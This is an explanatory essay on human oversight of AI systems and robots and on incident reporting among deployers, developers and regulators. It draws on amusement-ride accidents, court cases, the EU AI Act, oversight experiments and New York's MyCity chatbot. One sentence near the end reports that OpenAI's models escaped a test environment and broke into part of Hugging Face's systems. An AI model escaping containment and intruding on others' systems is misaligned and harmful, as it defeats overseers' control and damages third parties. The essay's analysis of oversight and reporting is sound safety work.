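They had plenty of time, since the computer had already halted the train. They could also have seen the problem on the control room's screens, which showed camera pictures of most of the track, but nobody checked. They misunderstood the situation and were allowed to override an automatic stop without anyone else confirming that it was safe. A supervisor should be free to stop a machine alone, but restarting one after an automatic stop should require a second check.

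The owner, Merlin, suggested in an early press release that human error had caused the accident, but later pleaded guilty to a safety offence. Chambers blamed the company's system of work. He found that a written procedure, with one person in overall charge and a structured check of the track before any restart, could easily have prevented the collision. Merlin had relied on the manufacturer's initial training and hoped that engineers would pass it on to their colleagues, an approach Chambers called "woefully inadequate". He fined the company £5 million, after a one-third reduction for the guilty plea. A hospital could repeat this mistake if the developer trains the first group of nurses to use a screening tool and nurses hired later learn only from those colleagues.

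Merlin had also planned poorly for an accident. Seventeen minutes passed before anyone called the emergency services, and the passengers hung about 20 feet (6 metres) above the ground for four to five hours. HSE tells ride operators not to rely on the emergency services alone. A shopping centre with a robot show should decide beforehand who will give first aid and who will keep the crowd away from a robot that has fallen but may still be moving.

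### How closely someone has to watch

English law does not require constant supervision of everything that might hurt a child. In *Harris v Perry*, parents hired a bouncy castle and a bungee run for their triplets' tenth birthday. While the mother had her back to the castle to help a child on the bungee run, a 15-year-old did a somersault and his heel hit a younger boy's head, causing a serious and permanent brain injury. The trial judge held the parents liable for not watching the castle continuously and for letting children of different sizes play together, according to Davies' *Landmark appeal in bouncy castle brain injury case*.

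The Court of Appeal overturned this in July 2008. It accepted that a reasonable parent could foresee a collision and some injury, as in contact sports, but not that serious injury was likely. Waters Solicitors' *Bouncy Castle Judgement Overturned* (2009) notes that the hire contract required constant supervision, but the court still found the mother's supervision reasonable. It also refused to judge her by written safety guidance that she had not seen and had no reason to look for.

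A business could not rely on that last point so easily, because a court would expect it to read the manual for a machine it hires. Stricter supervision may also be needed, as New Law Journal's *Harris v Perry* (2008) reports the court's view that some activities involve an unacceptable risk to children without supervision, "or even constant surveillance". The risk from a robot that waves from behind a barrier is closer to that of the bouncy castle, but a robot that kicks beside a crowd probably needs somebody watching all the time, since serious injury is foreseeable, particularly after the accidents in China.

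Supervisors also have to warn people about dangers they can't easily see. In the summer of 2014, Leeds City Council ran a laser-gun game for children in a dark inflatable hangar at Kirkstall Abbey. Raised ridges separated the hangar's nine sections. About 30 seconds after going in, a ten-year-old boy tripped over a ridge and his laser gun hit his front teeth.

Manning (2018), in *CC (by his litigation friend MC) v Leeds City Council*, reports that the council had identified this danger four months earlier. Its risk assessment required staff to warn participants about the ridges, but the script it gave them only had them tell children not to run. Three similar accidents had happened in the previous week. The trial judge found the council negligent, and the High Court dismissed its appeal in 2018. The council argued that a warning would have made no difference because the boy had seen the change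 in level. The court replied that he could not judge its height in the dim light, and that the council knew it was a hazard.

The council had supervisors and a risk assessment, but the information in the assessment never reached the supervisors. The same could happen at a robot show if the rental firm knows that nobody can interrupt a routine, as in Linyi, but the staff at the safety line only ask parents to keep back. Parents would probably hold on to their children more firmly if they knew that nobody could stop the robot.

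### What the EU AI Act requires of the supervisor

Under Article 26(2) of the AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The text on the European Commission's help site does not define these terms. Competence and training relate to understanding, and authority has its ordinary meaning. Support presumably includes enough time and staff, so a deployer that asks one nurse to check 400 alerts in a shift would struggle to show that it had complied.

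The other two conditions depend more on how the provider designed the system. Article 14 requires the provider to make the system possible for people to oversee, including by monitoring it, disregarding or reversing its output, and halting it with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff to carry out the provider's oversight measures. Neither article sets a maximum stopping time or a limit on how many systems one person may supervise.

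Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification. A shop that scans customers' faces for suspected thieves may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule has exceptions for police and border work.

Article 14 of the Act also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system recommends. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes this as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. But overseers who know about the bias can still rely too much on the system.

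The Act does not specify what kind of expertise an overseer needs. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), deployers usually choose either experts in the subject, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or people trained to detect AI failures. A radiologist can recognise a tumour that a program missed, but may not know that the program performs worse on images from an older scanner. A hospital probably needs both kinds of knowledge, though one person could have both.

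### Do supervisors catch the errors?

In recent experiments, people who checked an AI system's work missed many of its errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed ratings that a group of AI agents had given to teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were wrong by four points, but only 29% of those wrong by two.

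*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) found lower rates in real scientific work. In three experiments, a human working with a lead AI agent and several sub-agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the sub-agents' errors. These figures probably understate what a person working alone could find, because the AI agents corrected many errors themselves. The human checked whether the results made physical sense, while the agents tended to diagnose faults from code and logs.

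Showing people more information does not necessarily help them catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. With a long display of every step, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Staff asked about such a display would probably say it was better, even if it had not made them more accurate.

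Wrong advice can also make experts less accurate than they would be alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Even among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped them greatly, but incorrect advice lowered their accuracy below what they had achieved unaided.

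Human oversight may also fail to correct discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. About a third worked alone, a third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants with either AI followed its advice in 55% of cases, according to the researchers' conference summary. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants could override it to suit their own preferences.

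None of these experiments tested a hotel receptionist or a robot operator, and the errors were often more frequent than in a working product. Real supervision could therefore be better or worse than in the experiments. A supervisor may learn a familiar system's weaknesses, but she may also stop paying attention if it goes wrong only once a month. Still, the results are consistent enough that a deployer shouldn't assume its staff will catch most errors.

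A deployer can measure how well its staff catch the system's errors. Airports add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A hotel chain could similarly plant 20 wrong answers about allergies among the drafts its staff review, making sure none reaches a guest. If staff catch only nine, the chain knows it can't rely on their review alone.

### Supervisors who are there to take the blame

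If people catch so few errors, a deployer may have another reason for keeping a supervisor. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. On this view, requiring human oversight gives companies someone to blame and lets regulators approve systems they would otherwise question.

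The Smiler case offers some support for this. In its first public explanation, Merlin pointed to its staff, and Chambers gave the company less credit for accepting responsibility because it had been willing to blame them. After the accident in Xiangyang, the museum's manager likewise pointed to the operator. A supervisor's authority can also be weaker than it looks. In follow-up interviews, participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

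The objection is valid only for supervisors who lack one of the four conditions. The engineers at Alton Towers could have prevented the collision by looking at a screen, and with a better procedure they would have looked. Courts can also look beyond the operator's actions to the organisation's, as Chambers did. A useful test of a supervisor's authority is whether anyone has stopped the system without getting into trouble for it. A robot operator who would lose her next booking for halting a show because a child came too close has no real authority to stop it.

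### Stopping a robot in time

Engineers use a simple formula to decide how far people must be from a dangerous machine:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the danger and the point where someone's approach triggers a stop. K is the person's approach speed, T is the time from that trigger until the machine stops moving, and C is an extra distance that allows for, say, an arm reaching past a sensor. The calculations here take C as zero.

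Suppose a supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice a child crossing the safety line and press the stop button, and the robot takes another second to stop. T is then 2.5 seconds. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the child covers 1.6 × 2.5 = 4 metres, so the line has to be at least 4 metres from the danger. If nobody can interrupt the routine for 10 seconds, the distance grows to 16 metres. Children often run, so the table also gives distances for 3 metres per second.

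| Time until the robot stops | Distance needed if the child walks | Distance needed if the child runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 seconds | 2 m | 3.75 m |
| 2.5 seconds | 4 m | 7.5 m |
| 10 seconds | 16 m | 30 m |

With a rope 2 metres from the danger, the supervisor must react and the robot must stop within 1.25 seconds. Nobody can rely on a person to react that fast throughout an afternoon. The centre should also measure the distance to the rope from the furthest point the robot's foot could reach, and add any distance the robot might travel towards the audience. The Xiangyang robot took two steps forward before it kicked. Stopping a humanoid robot can also be dangerous, because it may fall if it loses power while balancing on one leg.

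Few shopping centres have 16 metres free on every side of a stage. A centre could instead put up a hard barrier that a small child can't climb, which makes the supervisor's reaction time matter much less. Or it could ask the rental firm to divide the routine into two-second sections, with a chance to stop after each. If the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, T would be 3.5 seconds and the distance for a walking child would be 5.6 metres. If neither is possible, the centre can leave the kicks out of the routine.

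Zhou Di, a senior engineer whom 胡 interviewed, recommends much the same. He says that kicks and swinging arms need hard barriers, and that robots performing in public should run with limits on force and range of movement. Many shows leave these limits off for effect. He also warns that crowds can block a robot's sensors, and that operators may be unfamiliar with the emergency stop or unable to reach it easily. The former rental worker in the same article said that his firm left security at the venue to the host. Under such an arrangement, the crowd could go unwatched if the host assumes the operator is watching it.

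The trial scheme in Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area requires some of this supervision at commercial robot performances. The authorities oversee the robots throughout a performance, and the trial began with two safety officers for each robot. The scheme is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets companies try something new under closer official control than usual. The zone had launched a similar scheme for virtual performers in June 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Digital Humans Now Permitted for Commercial Shows* (2026).

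The scheme also uses electronic fences, meant to keep each robot inside its performance area. They would help with a robot that leaves its planned path, as one did in Chengdu, but they don't stop a child from walking in. Keeping people out still depends on the officers, physical barriers and distance. The scheme covers commercial performances, so it might not cover a rehearsal in a science museum like the one in Xiangyang. Requiring officers is better than relying on an operator to control the robot and watch the crowd at the same time, though it is too early to say whether the scheme prevents injuries.

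### Three ways to watch a chatbot

A chatbot answers within seconds, so an employee reading along usually can't stop a dangerous answer before the guest sees it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions for a human supervisor: "in the loop", approving each decision; "on the loop", watching and intervening in exceptions; and "over the loop", setting goals and reviewing overall performance. For a chatbot, these correspond roughly to live review, automatic alerts and sampling.

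| Method | How it works | Can it stop a bad answer? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live review | An employee approves each answer before the guest sees it | Yes, if the employee spots the error | Slow and expensive, and reviewers tire |
| Automatic alerts | Software flags risky answers for an employee to check | Only if the system holds the answer back until then | Misses some errors and raises false alarms |
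| Sampling | An employee reads a selection of past conversations | No, but it can prevent later ones | Rarely finds uncommon errors |

Suppose that 20 of the hotel chain's 20,000 monthly conversations contain a dangerous answer. If reviewing a conversation takes one minute, reviewing them all live takes about 333 hours a month, roughly the work of two full-time employees. Reviewing only the 400 conversations about allergies takes less than seven hours, although somebody has to be available whenever a guest asks about an allergy.

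Sampling takes much less work, but reading 200 random conversations gives only an 18% chance of finding any of the 20 dangerous answers. An alert system that flags 90% of dangerous answers and 2% of harmless ones will catch 18 of the 20, but it will also raise about 400 false alarms, or about 22 for every real one. A tired receptionist may then start releasing answers without checking them, much as the engineers at Alton Towers overrode a stop they took for an old fault.

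The chain should therefore use live review or a fixed list of approved replies for allergies, and alerts for other subjects where a wrong answer could injure someone. Sampling is still worthwhile because it can uncover kinds of error that nobody thought to set an alert for. Complaints from guests are also useful, but they are a poor substitute for these checks because most people who receive a wrong answer don't know it is wrong.

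### When to take a faulty system down

In autumn 2023 New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot running on Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions about the city's rules. In March 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY found that it told businesses they could take a share of their workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in New York. They also found that it told landlords they could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal there except in rare circumstances.

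The city left the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams said that staff would fix the problems, and his chief adviser compared the chatbot to early online maps, which had improved with time. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the city changed the page to describe the chatbot as a "beta product" (a trial version) and told users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether she could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. Julia Stoyanovich, a researcher at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

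The city later improved some of the chatbot's answers and limited the questions it would take, but in March 2025 also extended it to general city services. The city supervised the chatbot through weekly reports on its answers. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) questioned these reports. The city's technology office claimed over 95% accuracy, but the auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025 when they counted every question asked. The August report recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors easily got different answers by asking the same question twice. Someone who reads each conversation once can't notice this fault. Users gave little warning either, rating only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively, though they asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August.

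The technology office rejected the auditors' findings and said it had no plans to move the chatbot out of its trial phase. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said he would end it to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone, though city agencies still use many other AI tools.

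Business owners would have lost little if the city had withdrawn the chatbot in 2024, because it drew on web pages that they could read themselves. The best argument for leaving it online was that it answered many questions correctly at any hour, and that real questions would help the city improve it. But city employees could have tested it with those questions while it was offline.

The disclaimers were a poor substitute for withdrawing the chatbot. In a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents already said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. They disliked general warnings and preferred guidance on how to check results. The city's page advised users to check the chatbot's answers against its links, but no warning to users could protect the waiter whose tips an employer took or the tenant whose voucher a landlord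 refused, since neither ever saw the chatbot or its disclaimer.

A deployer should take a function offline as soon as it knows of a fault that could seriously harm someone, unless it can reliably block the fault or taking the function offline would do more harm. The rest of the system can often stay online. In March 2024, for example, New York could have blocked questions to its MyCity chatbot about employment and housing and kept those about opening hours, provided the block worked. The AI Act's duty to suspend a high-risk system that may present a risk would not normally cover a chatbot like MyCity, but the rule is sensible for any deployer to adopt.

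A deployer can stick to such a rule more easily if it sets the limits before launch, when nobody has a failing project to defend. The hotel could decide that one wrong answer about an allergen suspends all allergy answers the same day, and that three wrong answers about check-in times only lead to a correction. It should also decide who tells the builder about the fault and who may switch the function back on. Before doing so, that person should repeat the questions the system got wrong, in several wordings.

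## Passing safety information between deployer and developer

A hotel that finds a fault in its chatbot's allergy answers can protect its own guests by switching those answers off, but guests at other hotels with the same chatbot remain at risk until somebody tells those hotels about the fault. Safety information can travel along four routes, and each allows a different party to act.

| From | To | Example | What the recipient can do |
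|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Developer | A hotel tells the builder that its chatbot called granola with almonds nut-free | Find the cause and fix it |
| Deployer | Regulator | A shopping centre reports that a robot injured a child | Investigate, and compare the accident with others |
| Developer | All deployers | A robot maker warns every owner about a joint that can break | Stop using the robot or repair it |
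| Deployer | Deployer | One museum tells the next that a robot stepped towards the audience | Take precautions before anyone has found the cause |

A regulator may know about an accident for months while other deployers carry on as before. Before the Dreamspace accident, nobody passed the warnings from Liverpool on to the next host.

### Accident reports and bulletins for rides

Amusement ride operators report serious accidents to a regulator. In Florida, the owner of a ride must phone the state within four hours of an accident that sends a rider to hospital, and follow up in writing within 24 hours. The owner must also report a safety defect that closes a ride for more than four hours, even if nobody was hurt.

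Britain's accident reporting rules, known as RIDDOR, cover businesses of all kinds. Whoever controls the premises must report a work-related accident if a member of the public goes straight from there to hospital for treatment. A British shopping centre would therefore probably have to report such an injury if a robot kicked a visitor, although no AI statute requires it to.

Ride makers send information in the other direction through manufacturer's bulletins, which are notices to every owner of a model about a hazard or a required action. The maker is well placed to write them because it knows the design and can combine reports from owners who don't know of each other.

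### The Fire Ball accident

The Dutch company KMG built the Fire Ball, a travelling ride, in 1999. A boom swung like a pendulum, and six arms at its lower end each carried a spinning gondola with four seats. On 26 July 2017 the ride passed a state inspection and opened with the rest of the Ohio State Fair. That evening a gondola broke off during a ride. Tyler Jarrell, who was 18, died at the scene, and seven other riders went to hospital. One of them, Jennifer Lambert, died of her injuries in September 2018.

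The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) opened an investigation because of news reports. Its investigator found rust over the entire inside of the broken arm. Officials had also inspected the ride at earlier stops, but nobody could see into the arm from outside.

The day after the accident, KMG told owners of the same model to stop running it. There were 43 of these rides worldwide, 11 of them in the United States. In early August the company announced that corrosion had thinned the beam's wall over the years until the beam broke. An association of ride safety officials circulated a bulletin warning that such a beam could fail "under normal operation". The bulletin called on owners to sandblast the beams clean and examine the whole interior with an endoscope, a thin camera on a cable.

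The bulletin concerned one model, but other rides also have hollow beams. In *Ohio State Fair Fatal Ride Incident*, Kumagai (2017), who led an engineering division at the CPSC, wrote to the ASTM committee that sets standards for rides. He explained that water could collect or condense inside a beam, and that a visual inspection of the assembled ride would not detect the resulting corrosion. He asked the committee to develop requirements to keep water out of critical parts, a way to look inside beams, and criteria for judging corrosion and deciding what to do about it. The letter gave the views of the agency's staff, and the committee was free to decline.

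The owner had bought the ride second-hand about a year after KMG built it, and had no service records from the first owner. He gave the investigator two bulletins he thought were relevant, from 2007 and 2017. The CPSC's released version of the investigation report omits the text of both, so it does not show whether he had an earlier warning about corrosion.

After the accident, owners quickly received warnings with exact instructions. But for 18 years before that, there had been no warning to pass on, because nobody seems to have looked inside the arm. Reporting rules only spread information about problems somebody has already noticed, so they can't replace inspection. In 2019 Ohio passed "Tyler's Law", which strengthened inspections for corrosion and metal fatigue and made owners keep records of a ride's repairs and travels.

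### When a bulletin arrives and nobody acts

A manufacturer's bulletin helps only if the owner acts on it. In November 2021 ASTM began work on a proposal to change F770, its standard for operating amusement rides. *Revision of F770-21a Standard Practice for Ownership, Operation, Maintenance, and Inspection* (2021) proposes "a more active response to manufacturer bulletins", particularly those that recommend or require action. Owners would also have to keep copies of bulletins for themselves and for regulators. An inspector could then ask to see each bulletin and evidence that the owner had done the work. ASTM's entry for the proposal shows it in a second ballot and gives no result.

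A deployer of AI can adopt the same practice without waiting for a standard by naming one person to receive safety notices, keeping every notice, and recording what that person did about it and when. A hotel that bought its chatbot through a reseller should check that the builder has the hotel's address, or notices may go to the reseller's sales department. Rented robots pose the same problem as the Fire Ball, because the maker knows the first buyer but the robot may since have changed owners or be on hire in another city.

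The builder of a chatbot has an advantage over KMG, because it can repair every copy remotely within hours. But it can also do so without telling anyone. If the builder corrects the allergy answers on Tuesday night and says nothing, the hotel won't know that Monday's answers may have been wrong, and it can't warn the guests who received them. When the builder repairs a fault that could have injured someone, it should therefore send deployers a notice giving the dates on which the fault was present.

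### How American hospitals report device failures

Hospitals also depend on machines that other companies designed, and US law sets deadlines for them to report failures. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audited the federal government for Congress, found that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of their problems with medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The more serious the problem, the less likely they were to report it. Congress responded with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which requires hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities to report deaths and serious injuries.

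| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury of the same kind | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A summary of the year's reports | FDA | 1 January |
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could lead to either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
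| Manufacturer | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm | FDA | 5 working days |

A hospital must report if the information it has reasonably suggests that the device may have contributed, even without proof that the device was at fault. The rules count a user's mistake as one way a device can contribute. This is sensible, because a designer needs to know if nurses keep pressing the wrong button. The FDA also publishes reports in a searchable database, so one hospital can find out what went wrong at another.

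Hospitals still fail to report many incidents involving medical devices. In 2016 the FDA described inspections of 17 hospitals, chosen because of known problems with contaminated endoscopes and a surgical instrument that could spread cancer. Some had not reported deaths or serious injuries, and staff often did not know the reporting rules or had no training in them. Because of how the FDA chose the hospitals, these results do not give a national rate of underreporting. Nobody can calculate one, since that would require a count of the unreported events.

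Manufacturers are often late as well. Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million of their reports from 2019 to 2022 and found that about 71% reached the FDA within 30 days, while about 9% took more than six months.

Compliance is patchy, even though these duties have existed for over 30 years and apply to organisations with safety departments. A museum or hotel would probably do worse, because its staff have even less reason to see a wrong answer or a stumbling robot as reportable.

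### Reporting a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has its own chain of reports for high-risk systems, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI tool to rank emergency calls, which is a high-risk use. The tool ranks a man with a heart attack too low, the ambulance arrives late and he dies. Articles 26(5), 72 and 73 then work as follows:

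1. Monitoring: the service watches how the tool performs, following the provider's instructions, and passes information to the provider "where relevant". Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the tool's life.
2. Risk: if the service has reason to think that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. This applies before anyone gets hurt, for example when a dispatcher notices that the tool ranks chest pain too low.
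3. Serious incident: once the service has identified the death as a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator.
4. The provider's report: the provider must report to the regulator as soon as it establishes or suspects a causal link, and within 10 days of learning of a death.
5. Investigation: the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the tool in a way that could obscure the cause.
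6. Official response: the regulator must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report and notify the European Commission immediately.

*Article 73* gives the provider 15 days to report most other serious incidents. The deadline falls to two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or is also a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries. The provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete report and send the rest later.

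The text on the European Commission's help site attaches the duty to suspend use to the second step, not the third. A service that considered the death a freak event might therefore argue that it could keep using the tool. That would be hard to defend, since a death normally gives a deployer reason to suspect a risk. The duty also refers only to risks from use "in accordance with the instructions". If staff had ignored the instructions, the service would already have breached another part of Article 26 and should stop them from doing so again.

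The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* says that "immediately" means within 24 hours for deployers. It also proposes that a deployer should treat a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. The provider's obligations then pass to the deployer. For example, if the ambulance service identified the incident and wrote to the provider at 9 a.m. on Monday but had no answer by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, it would then have to take over those obligations.

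The 24-hour rule prevents a provider from blocking a report by not responding. However, an ambulance service can describe what happened but can't investigate a model whose internals it has never seen. The draft does not specify whether an automatic acknowledgement counts as an answer, and its list of reasons for treating a provider as unreachable is unfinished. A deployer should ask for a named contact who will reply personally.

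The draft is also narrower than American device law in that it would exclude incidents that result from wrong or unexpected use, unless the provider could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. A provider might therefore decide not to report the death because a dispatcher's mistake caused it, even though a confusing screen had caused the mistake. This argument would fail under the American rule, which counts user error.

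No final version of this guidance appears to exist as of December 2026. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by August 2025. The Commission published a draft in September 2025 and accepted comments until 7 November. Interoperable Europe, an EU portal for public administrations, then listed incident reporting among the subjects on which the Commission would develop guidance during 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still described the guidance as a draft after the amendments of July 2026. Deployers can plan around the 24-hour limits, but these could change.

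*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the power to halt AI systems, proposes that deployers report serious incidents to the regulator and the provider at the same time. The provider can switch the tool off for every customer, which is a reason to tell it first, but it also has an interest in how the incident is first described to the regulator. Simultaneous reporting seems better, because the deployer only has to send one more email and the provider can act just as quickly.

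Other deployers may not be told about a serious incident. If a provider has reason to think that its system breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct the system and, where applicable, inform deployers. But no article requires it to send every deployer an account of each serious incident, as a ride maker might in a bulletin. Authorities must also protect trade secrets in the information they receive.

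For many medical devices, the AI Act limits a hospital's serious incident reports to breaches of fundamental-rights law and leaves deaths and injuries to the EU's medical device rules. None of these steps apply to a hotel chatbot or an AI museum guide, because these systems are not high-risk.

Many countries have no comparable rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers places such as Britain, Australia and Israel. Of its 105 entries on serious incident reporting, 27 describe a rule or recommendation and 78 record that there is none.

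### One wrong answer on its way to the model developer

Suppose the hotel's documents correctly list almonds in the granola, but the chatbot tells a guest that the granola has no nuts. She eats it and needs hospital treatment. The model caused the error, and any other chatbot that uses the same model could make the same error. A report of the error has to pass through several parties before those chatbots' users are safer.

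| Step | What should happen | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Guest to hotel | She tells the hotel what the chatbot wrote | She blames the kitchen and never mentions the chatbot |
| Reception to manager | Staff save the conversation and report it | They apologise, offer a refund and treat it as a complaint |
| Hotel to builder | The manager sends the conversation, the documents and the time | The contract is with a reseller whose helpdesk only knows about bookings |
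| Builder to model developer | The builder sends the exact text that the model received and the model's version | The builder rewrites its instructions and considers the matter closed |
| Model developer to other builders | The developer warns builders whose chatbots answer questions about food | It does not know which builders those are |
| Builders to hotels | Each builder tells its customers what to check | It repairs the chatbot without telling anyone |

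The report is most likely to stall between the builder and the model developer. The builder can protect its own customers by adding an instruction or a list of approved replies, but then gains little by writing to the model developer. It may not know that the model was at fault, because the model's answer also depends on the builder's instructions and on how the builder's software selects extracts from the hotel's documents.

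Rare errors are hard to reproduce. If a model makes an error once in 500 attempts, a developer that repeats the same input 50 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. It would need roughly 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance. A developer that receives only a screenshot could easily reply that it could not reproduce the error. The deployer should send the complete input and the settings, and say how often the error occurred when it tried again.

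Organisations further down the supply chain also have trouble getting information from those above them. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on hiring systems that contain another company's model. Their paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describes how hard it is for the system's provider to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, before and during use, and argues that this makes it harder for the deployer to supervise the system.

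Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act do not require a system's provider to report a failure to the developer of the model inside it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a national regulator can ask the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, for information about the model if it can't finish investigating a high-risk system without it. The AI Office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The system's provider can also complain to the AI Office if it believes the model's developer has broken the Act. A company that made both the model and the high-risk system generally reports serious incidents directly to the AI Office.

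The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note from a group of law firms, quotes the rule that they must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay. A developer can only report incidents it knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its own models when they escaped from the test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so OpenAI didn't have to rely on a deployer to tell it what had happened. It reported the incident to the AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

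Losses at each step compound. If hotels notice half of the dangerous answers and report half of those to the builder, and the builder forwards half of the reports, the model developer learns of one in eight.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that model developers, platforms and deployers agree on clear handoffs before an incident occurs. The hotel's contract could give the builder one working day to acknowledge a safety report. An error that persists with another hotel's documents would suggest that the model is at fault, so the contract could also require the builder to forward reports of such errors to the model developer and tell the hotel what the developer replied.

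### What companies disclose to investors

Public records of AI incidents come mostly from journalists, and the companies involved rarely add to them in their financial reports. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 9,001 incidents from three public databases with companies' filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. For 1,901 of these incidents, they had filings made before and after the event by a company involved in it.

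Companies reported 33 of these incidents (1.7%) in their SEC filings. This figure excludes incidents that a company disclosed only to a safety regulator, to its customers or on its website. It therefore does not measure how often deployers tell developers about failures, or how often either tells a safety regulator.

Much of the silence also has an innocent explanation. Companies must tell investors only about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and one misleading answer makes no difference to the value of a company like Alphabet. The sample also excludes organisations that are not registered with the SEC, including most hotels and museums.

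Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether companies had warned investors about the general type of risk before an incident. Companies had done so in 58% of cases where they provided the system, but in only 24% where they just deployed it. The researchers suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. Deployers may also know less about what can go wrong.

Some of the evidence in favour of making more reports public comes from other industries. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The AI Act sends serious incident reports to authorities, not to the public, so it does not put the same pressure on companies.

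### Fear of liability and protected reporting

When an organisation reports a failure, a victim's lawyer may later use the report in court, and English law gives limited protection against this. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a railway worker's widow asked for the internal report on the collision that killed him. The railway had prepared it partly to prevent further accidents and partly for its lawyers. The House of Lords ordered the railway to disclose it because legal advice had not been its main purpose. A shopping centre that reported an injury to a robot maker to prevent another one would probably have to disclose its report too.

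Protected reporting is meant to remove this deterrent. Under the American device law, private parties can't use a hospital's report as evidence in a civil lawsuit unless whoever made it knew that it contained false information. In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the rules to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if no crime or accident was involved. According to act legal, the European Commission states that reporting a serious incident involving a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protection is weaker because a court might still consider the facts in the report.

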